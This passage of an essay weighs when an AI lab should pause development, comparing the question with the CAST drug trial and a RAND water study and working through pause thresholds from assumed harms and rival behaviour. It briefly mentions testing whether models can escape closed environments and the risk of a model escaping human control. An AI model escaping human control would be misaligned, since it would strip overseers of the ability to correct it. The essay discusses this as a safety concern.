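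Frontier AI also lacks a control group. CAST could compare 730 patients with 725 similar ones, but nobody can rerun the decade without Anthropic or OpenAI and compare the number of catastrophes. RAND's analysts couldn't make that kind of comparison either, but they had a model of how water moves through the region, based on decades of records. No comparable model exists for how hard alignment is or how rivals would react. Labs can repeat smaller experiments many times, such as testing whether a model can escape a closed environment, and set boundaries for those. Predicting the behaviour of a much more capable model from the results is still a matter of judgement.

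Finally, an AI lab may not get a second chance. CAST's board learned that the drugs were dangerous from the deaths of 56 people taking them, and the water agency had time to watch its reserves for five years. A lab that trains a new model every 90 days would train about 20 in that time, and if one of them escaped human control, it might be too late for anyone to act on the lesson. The signals therefore have to come from much earlier and milder events than a loss of control, and the standard of proof has to be lower.

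How much lower depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose that pausing does 1 unit of harm if the danger isn't real, and continuing does 20 units if it is. A lab should then pause once it thinks the danger has more than about a 5% chance of being real (1/21). Waiting for evidence as strong as CAST's would be reckless. But if rivals would use the pause to take the lead, a mistaken pause might do 5 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 20% (5/25). If rivals would also cause most of the same damage anyway, so that continuing adds only 5 units, it rises to 50%. Rivals therefore weaken the case for stopping early that comes from having no second chance, and a lab that appeals to its rivals should say how far they raise its threshold.

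In the CAST case, the regulator's warning covered both encainide and flecainide, so neither drug gained patients from doubts about the other. Similarly, a lab that fears its rivals would gain if it stopped alone has reason to want an independent judge whose decisions bind those rivals too.
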